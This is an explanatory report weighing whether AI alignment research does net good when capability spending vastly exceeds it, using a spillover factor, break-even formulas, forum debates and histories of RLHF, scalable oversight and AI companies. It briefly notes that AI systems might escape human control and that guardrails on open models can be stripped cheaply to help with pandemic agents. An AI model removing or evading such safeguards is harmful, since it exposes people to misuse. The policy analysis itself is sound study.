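# Is AI alignment research a net positive when far more is spent on capabilities?

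## What the question asks

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Companies spend far more on capabilities than anyone spends on alignment, and people who worry about dangerous AI disagree about what that implies. Some conclude that alignment research is almost certain to help, because it is small and adds little to the much larger capabilities effort. Others think that a few results from alignment research sped up AI a great deal, and that this harm may outweigh the benefit.

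### Alignment, safety and capabilities

Authors define alignment differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that researchers currently work mostly on behaviour. For example, a team working on honesty looks for cases where a language model's answer contradicts information the model holds, then trains the model not to give such answers.

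AI safety research includes alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and protection against misuse. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers the organisations and institutions around the AI. Its recurring example is anomaly detection, software that picks up unusual behaviour in an AI system, or inputs unlike anything in its training, so that an operator or an automatic fail-safe can step in. Anomaly detection counts as monitoring rather than alignment because it doesn't change the system's goals.

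Casper and Mindermann (2026) divide the field differently. They give a separate section to societal resilience, meaning preparation for AI failures and misuse that prevention fails to stop, and include the screening of commercial DNA orders in it. Nobody expects that screening to improve language models, so an answer about alignment research may not apply to safety research as a whole. Anyone who quotes a figure for "safety" has to say which of these kinds of work it covers.

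Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A training method that brings a model to the same accuracy with half the data would be a clear example of a capabilities advance.

Some work plausibly counts as both alignment and capabilities research. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Teaching a model what people want is an alignment aim, but people also want correct and clever answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore warn that training on such preferences can amount to making the model more intelligent in general. They find the same difficulty in research on truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Accuracy is a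 capability, so they advise teams that want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

Most alignment researchers seem to accept some overlap between alignment and capabilities work. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a survey in which about 65% of them disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of also advancing capabilities. Disagreeing with these statements commits a researcher to little, because "some probability" could mean one in a thousand, and a person could reject both statements and still be very worried about the side effects.

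This report calls those side effects spillover and measures them with *k*, the amount of capability spending that would have the same effect on AI progress as one dollar of alignment work. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general phenomenon "capabilities externalities". The essay *AI acceleration from a safety perspective* gives the example of alignment researchers who accidentally discover a more efficient training technique. A *k* of 0 means alignment work does nothing for capabilities, and a *k* of 1 means it speeds AI up as much as the same amount spent directly on capabilities. *k* could also be greater than 1, for example if an alignment team found something that capability teams had overlooked. With a *k* of 10, a $1 million alignment project would advance AI as much as $10 million of ordinary capability spending.

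### What "net positive" is measured against

A piece of work is net positive if it makes a catastrophe from AI less likely than it would have been without the work. Most participants have in mind an existential catastrophe, which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as a permanent curtailing of humanity's long-term potential, although some would include lesser disasters. An alignment method's other benefits, such as making a chatbot more pleasant to use or more profitable to sell, matter only if they change the chance of catastrophe.

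The counterfactual is the same world without alignment research. Nobody can observe it, so every claim that the research is net positive or net negative rests on a guess about what would have happened without it.

- **What the researchers would have done instead.** If an alignment researcher would otherwise have joined a capabilities team, the alignment job looks better than if she would have become a lawyer.
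- **Whether someone else would have found the same thing.** Suppose an alignment team publishes a training method that another laboratory would have found eight months later. The team then deserves credit or blame for eight months, and not for everything that anyone ever built on the method. Disputes about past alignment work are very often disputes about the length of this gap.

Net positive is also a fairly low bar. Research that lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tiny amount clears it, even if the same money would have done far more good elsewhere.

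### Three questions that people run together

"Is alignment research a net positive?" can mean any of the following:

- Has the whole field been good so far?
- Does one more researcher, or one more dollar, do good now?
- Does this particular project do good?

The total effect of everything alignment researchers have done can differ from the marginal effect of adding one more researcher. Suppose that one early alignment method brought powerful AI two years closer, and that all alignment work since has done a modest amount of good. The total might well be negative. But the method is public and nobody can take it back, so its harm doesn't count against hiring a researcher today to work on anomaly detection unless there is reason to think her work will have a similar effect.

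Even in a field with an excellent record, an extra researcher might achieve little, because the field may have run short of good problems or of people able to supervise newcomers. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue more generally that an extra researcher will probably achieve less on a crowded problem, and even less on one where researchers can hardly make progress.

Neither answer settles much about a particular project. Even if the average dollar does good, some projects have almost no spillover and others have a lot, so a funder choosing between two applications has to assess each one. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their paper largely to help with this kind of assessment. They ask researchers to report a method's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety, and they want the balance between the two to improve.

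The three also call for different evidence. The history of RLHF bears mainly on the field's record. How much useful work the next grant would buy depends on the supply of people and ideas. The argument from the size of the budgets is really about the next dollar, though people often present it as a verdict on the field.

### Why faster progress counts as a cost

People who fear a catastrophe expect AI systems to eventually become powerful enough to escape human control, and they don't think anyone yet knows how to prevent this. If that point comes a year sooner, there is a year less to find out how and for governments to prepare. The AI safety company Conjecture argues in its post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that, for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans)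 above 10%, speeding up public progress towards it is "obviously bad", though unusual circumstances might require it.

Not everyone in the debate counts speed this way. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they differ on how severe the risks may become. Someone who thinks the risks are slight has little reason to worry about spillover. Others take catastrophe seriously but are still not sure that speed is bad. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the effect of greater capability on safety mixed, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more harm. Nick Bostrom went further in *Existential Risks* (2002), one of the founding papers on the subject. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) sooner or later, and that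 getting it early was desirable because it would help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. On a view like that, alignment research could be net positive even if *k* were large.

### Differential technological development

The same paper by Bostrom introduced differential technological development, an idea that nearly everyone in this debate uses. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably leak, and that for some technologies a single leak could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains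 that he offered this as an alternative to the view that technological progress as a whole should slow down.

Alignment research is meant to protect against dangerous AI, but it can also speed up the development of dangerous AI, so it has to be judged by how much it speeds up each. If dangerous systems are 25 years away and reliable protection is 30 years away, a project that brings the danger forward by one year and the protection forward by three helps, because it cuts the unprotected gap from five years to three. If the project brought both forward by one year, the gap would still be five years. This arithmetic assumes that both the danger and the protection can be dated, and that a year gained on one makes up for a year lost on the other. Part of the disagreement over alignment research is about whether those assumptions are true.

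It is also hard to say in advance which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme thought that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Nielsen also notes that Bostrom classed work on superintelligence as protective in 2002, which few people would do today. He thinks the label is often reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as improvements in aircraft safety, but becomes unreliable when people apply it to the long-run effects of new ones. Alignment research falls into the second category.

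Some people want to speed up progress on the AI abilities that would help with safety research, such as philosophical and conceptual reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* raises the objection that poor conceptual reasoning probably holds back AI development in general. A fix meant for safety researchers would then help everyone who builds AI, and leave less time for safety plans that need time.

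### The budgets, and four views of them

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States alone at $285.9 billion for 2025. Most counts of yearly spending on AI safety are well under a few billion dollars, and the amounts for individual funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* are mostly in the tens or hundreds of millions. The effort ratio is annual capability spending divided by annual safety spending, with a stated definition of each.

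Four views of the matter have serious defenders:

- **The budgets settle it.** Alignment research is so small that doubling it is cheap and worth a lot, and capabilities research is so large that accidental help from alignment hardly changes its pace.
- **Alignment research speeds up AI development.** Andrew Critch, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, wrote that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", and Nielsen, in a passage that *Guardrails vs Goal-directedness in AI Alignment* quotes, argued that practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments.
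- **The ratio is the wrong thing to measure.** Some research steps take years of calendar time however many people work on them, and some of the problems that alignment researchers solve are ones that companies would have had to solve anyway before they could release a product.
- **Alignment work that makes AI more useful is the kind to want.** Developers are going to build more capable systems in any case, and they will adopt a safety method much more readily if it also improves the product.

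## The argument from the size of the two budgets

A 2025 comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, gives the shortest statement of the view that the budgets settle the question. The commenter compares more than $600 billion a year of investment in AI, a figure taken from an opponent, with less than $0.2 billion a year for AI safety. Even if a dollar speeds up capabilities far more than alignment, the commenter argues, it is much easier to double the alignment effort than to "make even a dent" in the capabilities effort. The commenter concludes that anyone who works on alignment at all should "sleep peacefully at night knowing they are a net positive", barring unforeseeable bad luck.

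Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* makes the same case at greater length, with figures and reasoning so similar that Lee almost certainly wrote the comment too. The letter asks American policymakers to bring alignment spending into line with military spending, which Lee puts at 8,000 times as much. A government frightened by AI might also start building it, so Lee supposes that the letter adds $1 billion a year to both alignment and capabilities. Alignment spending, at $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion, would grow by five to ten times its present size, while capability spending, at $200 billion to $600 billion, would grow by between 0.2% and 0.5%.

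Lee argues that delay has no value by itself. If the Earth had formed 1,000 years later, AI would arrive 1,000 years later too, and nobody would be any safer. For Lee, capabilities have to advance slowly relative to alignment, so doubling alignment funding should do about as much good as halving capability funding. Lee allows that matching that halving might take four times the alignment funding, but thinks the conclusion holds for anything short of "insane differences".

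An earlier version of the argument, about governments, comes from a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay by Landau-Taylor (2025) in *Palladium* magazine. The commenter, reusing the text of an open letter called *A better “Statement on AI Risk?”*, put safety spending at $0.1 billion and capability spending at $200 billion. The commenter argued that a government that began to care much more about both would speed up alignment more, because safety spending can grow by many orders of magnitude and capability spending, which "already rivals the US military budget", cannot. The comparison with the military is loose, since the same comment puts the military budget at $800 billion, but the general point is sound. A thousandfold increase would bring safety spending to $100 billion a year and capability spending to $200 trillion,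 which is more than the whole world produces.

### The premises as a formula

None of these texts writes its premises out in full. The following small model, which is this report's own, does so.

Let *C* be yearly spending on capabilities and *S* yearly spending on safety, in dollars. Let *a* be the amount by which 1% more safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe, and *b* the amount by which 1% more capability spending raises it. The spillover is *k*, as before.

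One extra dollar of alignment work raises *S* by 100/*S* per cent, so its benefit is 100*a*/*S*. It also advances AI as much as *k* dollars of capability spending, which would raise *C* by 100*k*/*C* per cent, so its harm is 100*bk*/*C*. The benefit is larger than the harm when

*k* < (*a*/*b*) × (*C*/*S*)

The right-hand side is the break-even spillover. With the comment's figures, *C*/*S* is $600 billion divided by $0.2 billion, or 3,000.

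| Assumptions | Break-even *k* | A $1 million alignment project does net harm if it advances AI by more than |
|---|---|---|
| *a* equals *b*, and all of *C* counts | 3,000 | $3 billion of capability spending |
| *a* equals *b*, but only a tenth of *C* bears on frontier progress | 300 | $300 million of frontier spending |
| The same, and *a* is a tenth of *b* | 30 | $30 million of frontier spending |

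In the lower two rows, *k* counts only dollars spent on frontier progress, meaning progress in the most capable systems. The break-even figures scale with the ratio of the two budgets. If safety spending were $1 billion, for example, each break-even would be a fifth of what the table shows.

The margin is wide even in the bottom row. Most research projects, including most capabilities projects, do not produce progress worth thirty times what they cost. To show that the typical alignment project does harm, someone would have to argue either that alignment work is extraordinarily productive for capabilities or that it does almost nothing for safety.

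### Percentages or dollars

The formula treats a 1% increase as the unit that matters, as Lee does, and much of the argument depends on that choice. If each extra dollar of alignment work instead bought the same amount of safety whether the field spent $0.2 billion or $200 billion a year, and capability dollars also had a constant effect, the size of the budgets would make no difference. A funder would only need to know how much safety one dollar buys and how much danger *k* dollars of capability spending bring. Under this assumption, if capability money works far more efficiently than alignment money, as the comment concedes it may, alignment research could be harmful even with a *k* well below 1.

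The reason to think in percentages is diminishing returns. Many of the best projects in a very small field have probably not been done yet, while a field with hundreds of billions of dollars has already funded most of the good ideas it could. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but a field can also be small because it has few projects worth funding, in which case doubling its budget is cheap and achieves little. The size of the budgets can't show which kind of field alignment is.

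*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, a post by the people behind the open letter, models alignment progress as *A* = *T*√*N*, where *T* is the time available and *N* is the number of trained experts. Doubling the funding might double the number of experts, but progress would be only about 1.4 times as great, perhaps a bit less. Under this formula, 1% more experts means about 0.5% more progress. If capability progress grew in proportion to spending, and a percentage point of progress mattered equally on both sides, *a* would be half of *b*. Lee's less favourable exchange rate, four times the alignment funding for a halving of capabilities, gives the same ratio. This lowers the break-even in the top row from 3,000 to 1,500.

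### Whether alignment money does anything

Readers of the letter challenged *a* most strongly. One asked what the money would buy, and Lee admitted not knowing. Another said it was far from clear that spending could increase safety at all, and that its obvious result was acceleration.

Lee replied by considering a 50% chance that more money reduces AI risk about as well as it reduces risks that people understand, and a 50% chance that it does nothing. The expected benefit is then half as large, which is a small reduction when the budgets differ by a factor of thousands. This halves *a* again and lowers the break-even from 1,500 to 750. For the break-even to fall to 1, *a* would have to be 1/3,000 of *b*. A critic would have to be nearly certain that alignment funding is useless to defend that value, and the slow progress so far doesn't justify that much confidence.

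Some critics are nearly that pessimistic. In a LessWrong discussion about the AI company Anthropic, one of them said that a competent and reasonably well-funded organisation had worked on alignment for about two decades and had little to show beyond some initial insights. The person who made the budget argument replied that capabilities research had also made little progress for decades, until hardware became powerful enough. The critic rejected the comparison, saying that deep learning had produced a breakthrough that the whole field recognised every few years since 2006, while alignment had produced none.

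The same exchange contains another form of the budget argument. Its author argued that people should ask whether alignment research is more likely to save a world that would otherwise have been lost, or to lose a world that would otherwise have been saved. According to the author, people who think the research does harm instead ask whether it is more likely to succeed or to help someone build a superintelligence that kills everyone. The author argued that it would be strange if humanity could survive $200 billion of capabilities research with $0.1 billion of alignment research, but not $210 billion with $1 billion.

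The correction is right and fixes a common mistake. If AI would have killed everyone anyway, alignment research doesn't make the outcome much worse by contributing to it. The example with the two pairs of budgets is less persuasive. Capability spending rises by 5% and alignment spending rises tenfold, so the example looks strange only to someone who already thinks that ten times the alignment spending would help. The critic expects very little from that increase, and so gives more weight to the 5% rise in capability spending.

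### Bad luck and the average project

The formula uses the average value of *k*, which a few unusual projects can raise a lot. For example, 100 alignment projects might cost $1 million each. Ninety-nine might do nothing for capabilities, while one leads to a training method that advances AI as much as $10 billion of frontier spending would. The projects cost $100 million in total, so the average *k* would be 100. That average would be harmful if the break-even value were 30, but not if it were 300.

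This makes the comment's exception for unpredictable bad luck more important than it looks. A researcher who can't tell beforehand which project will be the unlucky one has to consider that risk when deciding whether to do the work. Her own project will very probably be harmless, but whether it is net positive in expectation depends on how often such accidents happen and how much harm they do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main candidate for an accident of this kind that has already happened.

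### What the argument would excuse

In the discussion about Anthropic, the author also applied this argument to companies that do both kinds of work. A company that adds comparable effort to alignment and capabilities should speed up alignment more, because far less is already spent on it. The author therefore hoped Anthropic would succeed, but admitted elsewhere to not being fully convinced that the company was a net positive.

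By the same formula, a company that spends *m* dollars on capabilities for every dollar it spends on alignment does net good when *m* + *k* is below the break-even. At a break-even of 3,000, a company could spend 99.9% of its budget on capabilities and 0.1% on alignment and still do net good, provided spillover is modest. At a break-even of 30, it would have to spend at least 3% on alignment. If *a* equals *b* and there is no spillover, every company that gives alignment a larger share than the world average does net good.

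Few people who worry about AI would accept the 0.1% company as a net positive. Their reluctance is some evidence that they don't really believe *a* equals *b*, or that they think most of the $600 billion has little to do with dangerous AI. The claim about an individual researcher is much more modest than the claim about the company, because she adds no capability spending directly and only her spillover counts against her.

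The same problem arises with governments on a larger scale. Landau-Taylor predicted that if activists convinced the American government that AI was the key to humanity's future, it would drive AI research for military purposes, as it had with other powerful technologies. One commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* called this their biggest disagreement with the essay, partly because military people seemed less likely than technologists to welcome the replacement of humans. Another suggested presenting AI to the government as a race to solve alignment, so that military projects would pursue alignment instead.

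Suppose Landau-Taylor is right, and a worried government adds $100 billion a year to capabilities and $1 billion to alignment. Starting from $200 billion and $0.1 billion, capability spending becomes 1.5 times as large (a little over half a doubling) and alignment spending 11 times as large (about three and a half doublings). By Lee's rule, this is still an improvement unless a doubling of capability spending does more than about six times as much harm as a doubling of alignment spending does good. If *a* is a tenth of *b*, as in the bottom row of the table, the change would make things worse. So the claim about governments is much less secure than the claim about researchers, and depends on how a government would divide its money.

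### Spending that is "close to AGI"

The table's second row comes from an objection people raised several years before Lee's letter. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She wanted researchers to take a model that might already know more than most people about some subject, such as health, and find ways to make it give the best advice it could. This is close to ordinary product development, so people immediately raised the question of spillover. Cotra defended her proposal by pointing out that AI as a whole received tens of billions of dollars a year, roughly 100 times what went into the kind of alignment work she proposed. She also expected spending on AI as a whole to grow faster in the short term.

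A commenter relayed Justin Shovelain's objection that alignment researchers may work on things closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than standard commercial or academic research is, while little of the general AI budget goes to matters "close to AGI". Much of that budget pays for things like recommendation systems or factory inspection, which hardly bring dangerous AI any nearer. The tens of billions spent on AI would then be the wrong figure to compare with alignment spending. The commenter still favoured Cotra's proposal on balance.

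A critic can include the objection in the formula either by reducing *C* to the part that affects frontier progress, as the table does, or by keeping the whole of *C* and giving alignment work a higher *k*, because a dollar spent near the frontier is worth ten average ones. Doing both would count the same point twice.

The objection had real force with the budgets of 2021. A ratio of 100 falls to 10 if only a tenth of the spending is relevant, and to 1 if *a* is also a tenth of *b*. At a break-even of 1, alignment work does good only if it advances AI less than the same money spent directly on frontier capabilities would. The same two discounts reduce a ratio of 3,000 to 30. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, since Cotra counted one kind of alignment work and Lee counts AI safety as a whole, but the discounts matter much less with a starting ratio of 3,000.

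The reply in the thread was that alignment work probably *is* worse at advancing AI. If it were much better than standard work for both alignment and capabilities, companies would be making a mistake by not doing it already, however little they cared about safety. The reply's author thought this could happen sometimes but wouldn't bet on the effect being large. Work designed to help with alignment should on average be worse at advancing capabilities, and vice versa.

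This is a good reason to expect *k*, measured in frontier dollars, to be below 1 for a typical project, but it is a weaker reason to expect the same of the average across a field. Companies overlook some research, especially when it seems to belong to another field, and the example of the 100 projects shows how much one oversight can affect the average. Also, if rivals can read a paper and copy the method, the company that funded it gets only part of the benefit, so some research could be very valuable to the industry without being worth funding for any one company. Alignment researchers who publish freely might do that kind of research.

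### If the real race is towards a ban

The 2025 comment concedes that some "reasonable world models" lead to a different answer. In one of them, alignment is hopelessly impractical, and the race is between AI capabilities and a government ban on AI development. The comment calls this view somewhat plausible.

The concession reduces *a* to zero if alignment results don't help in such a world, and multiplying by 3,000 doesn't change that. Any spillover would then make alignment research harmful, however large the gap between the two budgets.

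But few people are certain which race they are in. Suppose the chance that the race is towards a ban is *p*, and that faster AI does equal harm in both cases. Alignment work then brings its benefit with probability 1 − *p* but does its harm in either case, so the break-even is multiplied by 1 − *p*. For someone who thinks a race towards a ban is 90% likely, a break-even of 3,000 falls to 300, which is still comfortable, but a break-even of 30 falls to 3, which leaves little margin.

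The two kinds of race also overlap. The critic in the Anthropic discussion put most hope in some group gaining enough power to shut AI research down, but also gave alignment a 70% chance of success if capabilities research could stop for 150 years. On that view, a ban would largely serve to give alignment more time. Lee similarly argues that even if the United States, China and the European Union all halted advanced AI, other countries would continue, and capability funding would fall only to about a tenth of its former level. The race between capabilities and alignment would go on, with better odds for alignment.

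### Safety spending as a signal

The comment argues that even if only the ban matters, alignment spending would help in two ways. First, it would make people take the danger seriously. A few hundred million dollars is too little to affect capabilities much, so its main effect would be to make a serious effort against extinction risk seem normal. Second, large American spending on alignment would be a costly signal to China, believable because a country that didn't mean it wouldn't spend the money. Chinese negotiators could see that the Americans weren't using the risk as an excuse to get China to drop out of the race.

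Alignment spending works as a costly signal of fear only if it is a large expense, so the size of the two budgets weakens the author's argument. Doubling the $0.2 billion alignment budget would take one three-thousandth of the comment's figure for AI spending. A government that wanted only an excuse could easily afford that, and a Chinese official who looked at both budgets would more likely conclude that the Americans were racing. Spending tens of billions of dollars might be convincing, but funding one more researcher costs far less. Funding a method that also improves AI products is little evidence of fear, because a company has commercial reasons to pay for it.

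The effect on the public is more believable, because a subject with university posts and government grants is harder to laugh at. But the comment gives no evidence of how large this effect is, and the attention could also produce the military programme that Landau-Taylor expects. Lee fairly replies that anyone who hopes for a ban can't consistently object to the letter on those grounds, because a ban also requires governments to be frightened of AI. That reply applies better to public campaigns than to technical research, most of which politicians never hear about.

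### Attending to the worlds where actions matter

The author's other fallback is to concentrate on scenarios where their own actions matter, so they don't worry much about the possibility that survival depends on banning AI. They see no realistic way to ban it in every country, given that even small laboratories such as DeepSeek build formidable systems and that the world couldn't keep nuclear weapons from North Korea, which was a much easier task. If survival does depend on a ban, Earth is probably doomed, and civilisations would mostly survive on ocean planets with a single island nation, where no other country would be racing.

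The principle behind this is sound. A choice should depend on the difference it makes, and a world that is lost whatever anyone does can't favour one choice over another. (The ocean planets add nothing, since everyone involved already knows which planet they live on.)

But a small chance of a ban is different from no chance. Suppose a ban has a 5% chance of arriving in time, and each year of delay raises that chance by one percentage point. Losing a year to spillover then lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point. In this case people's actions still affect the outcome, and alignment research with any spillover does harm. To leave this case out, the author would have to show that more time would not make a ban more likely. The comparison with North Korea shows only that a ban would be hard.

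The author seems to have been more hopeful in the Anthropic discussion, arguing that if enough large countries believed the risk was desperate, they could negotiate a shutdown of the supply chain for advanced chips, and that this might slow AI for a long time, though probably not for 150 years. Because this would fall short of a complete ban, the date when dangerous AI arrives would still matter. The scenario therefore belongs in the calculation, with whatever probability the reader gives it.

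## The case that alignment research speeds up AI development

The budget argument depends on the assumption that alignment work hardly changes the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on AI. People who think alignment research has sped up AI reply that it attracted some of this money. If so, the spillover from an alignment project includes any investment it attracts, which could be far more than the project cost.

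### Obedient models make better products

The simplest version of the argument comes from Andrew Critch, who says that advances in safety and alignment nearly always bring powerful AI closer. Once a company can make a model do what people want, it can use that ability almost immediately. It can release products sooner because they do what customers want, and its programmers can build the next model faster because their internal tools do what they want.

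Critch doesn't conclude that people should stop doing alignment research. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was happening, and he accepts that faster progress could sometimes make humanity safer. His argument is aimed at researchers who want a field of technical work that is good whoever uses the results. He thinks no such field exists, and that alignment researchers have to ask who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

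Michael Nielsen puts more weight on investment. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Nielsen argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on their inside pages. He compares alignment methods to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so these systems are part of the reason nuclear weapons are a threat.

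Nielsen doesn't quite oppose practical alignment work either, but he describes a dilemma for people who take the danger seriously: humanity may have no chance of building safe systems without such work, but the work also hastens an outcome that will probably be bad. Nielsen (2025) is more pessimistic about the benefit in *ASI existential risk*. Groups that don't want guardrails can leave them out or remove them, and he cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. If one company's well-behaved model does little to protect the world from everyone else's, alignment work provides less safety, and a smaller boost to capabilities is enough to make it harmful on balance.

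Alignment research could attract enough investment in AI to matter, even though far more is already spent on capabilities. Suppose a $20 million alignment programme makes chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and investors respond by putting an extra $10 billion into frontier AI. The spillover *k* is then 500, which is above the break-even of 300 for someone who thinks only a tenth of AI spending affects the frontier, but well below the break-even of 3,000 for someone who thinks all of it does.

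But companies have a strong reason to look for a method worth billions of dollars, so the programme may only have brought the $10 billion forward by a year or so. Critch and Nielsen argue persuasively that useful alignment methods attract money, but neither shows how much later it would have arrived without those methods.

### Studying models helps developers improve them

Critch expects interpretability research to speed up AI development, because a developer who understands what goes on inside a model can find out why it fails and fix it. He makes a similar argument about truthfulness, since a model that reliably tells people the truth will also answer questions from someone building an unsafe AI.

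Alignment research on evaluation can speed up AI development more directly. Developers increasingly train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts, which requires a way to tell which attempts are good. A computer can check a sum or run a program, but it can't easily grade a research plan. Alignment researchers who work on "scalable oversight" develop methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, often with help from other AI systems. A method that grades research plans well enough to catch a misbehaving model also produces the grades needed to train a model to write better ones.

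In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) suggests that the lack of such grades may be the next big obstacle to more capable AI. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, gives the most detailed account of how alignment researchers advanced the field they were worried about. He expects most scalable oversight work to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to supervise much more capable ones. If he is right, the capability gain would come now and the safety gain might never come. This is a forecast, and Ngo offers no measurements to support it. He also gives no case in which interpretability sped up AI, and he praises Anthropic's early work on it.

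Safety researchers can also create a reason to build stronger models, because they want something realistic to study. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the work at OpenAI that scaled language models up to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the company trained GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Ngo says Amodei justified this scaling largely by its value for alignment. Ngo quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei said in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. As Ngo understands it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company.

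### People and companies

People who feared AGI were also among the first to believe that somebody could build it soon. Shane Legg gave talks warning about the risks of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for practical safety research, before he led the scaling work and then co-founded Anthropic.

Geoffrey Irving carried that belief from OpenAI to DeepMind. Ngo recounts that DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived. Irving told his new colleagues that they were falling behind, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Safety arguments also brought in junior staff. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined OpenAI's WebGPT project, the predecessor of ChatGPT, partly because they thought a model that could look things up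 would be more honest.

Irving later moved to the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that technical safety work inside AI companies improves safety and also speeds up AI as a whole. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He says it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

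Irving doesn't say here that his earlier work did harm, though people sometimes quote the statement as a confession. He also hasn't given up on alignment. He left the institute in 2026, for family reasons according to *Reflections on AISI*, and co-founded Resolution, an organisation that researches the alignment of superintelligence. He does think that time is short, and he answered "Now" when an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asked when would be the right time to slow AI down.

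Estimates of how much sooner powerful AI came because of people like these are all guesses, but even the sceptical ones are substantial. Ngo suggests that people clear-headed enough to worry about alignment early produced orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally clever mainstream researchers. One reader of the essay replied that Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia would have kept working on AI without these people, only more slowly and with less focus. Another put the acceleration at two to four years at most.

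Legg and Amodei sped up AI mainly by founding companies and building models, rather than by publishing alignment research. Their careers are therefore better evidence of what happens when concern about AI spreads than of what a research grant does. A grant to study anomaly detection, for example, is very unlikely to lead to a new AI company.

### The safety label

A company can point to its respected safety team when someone asks about the rest of its work. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, recalled that the company advised researchers to answer questions about existential risk by saying that such fears came from science fiction. They were to add that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design" because a team of expert researchers was building it, and then steer the conversation to uses in health or climate. The commenter said the guidance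 came from middle managers and changed after months of internal argument.

The label can also help companies recruit for capabilities posts. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends such work, has described a version of this objection to his own job. A recruiter might tell a candidate for a capabilities post that joining the company would indirectly support Marks's safety research, even if Marks thought the post was bad for the world. Marks found the objection sensible, though he doesn't want to spend time arguing about labels.

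Silence can have the same effect. Ngo writes that while Christiano worked at OpenAI, people took his thoughtfulness about alignment as evidence in favour of the company's overall strategy, and he never corrected them by publicly criticising that strategy. Ngo admits that he and most alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. Critch's more general explanation is that large alliances recruit by treating words like "safety", "alignment" and "security" as interchangeable, so that people who care about different things all feel they belong.

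Nobody has counted the employees, investors or politicians who were won over by the label. This channel is also the hardest to include in *k*, because the harm depends on how the company uses its reputation and may have little to do with the research that earned it.

### Ngo's argument about marginal reasoning

The arguments so far are about consequences, but Ngo doesn't base his essay on them. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to reason about consequences on that scale. His main claim is that money, prestige and the wish to matter easily bias how people in the field argue about marginal impact, and that a community which accepts such arguments will stop distinguishing alignment from capabilities.

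Suppose an AI company offers an alignment researcher a high salary. She can justify accepting by telling herself that someone less careful would otherwise take the job, that the company has to stay ahead of a more reckless rival, or that progress now prevents a more sudden jump later (the overhang argument). Any of these could be true, but she can't check them because each depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the salary gives her an incentive to believe at least one of them.

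A community could correct for this if its members challenged one another. Ngo says people in the alignment community, himself included, mostly didn't, because they were afraid to criticise powerful people and tended to assume good faith. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to argue that faster progress in algorithms would make a later glut of computing power less dangerous. Ngo took this at face value until he heard that Altman was also trying to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

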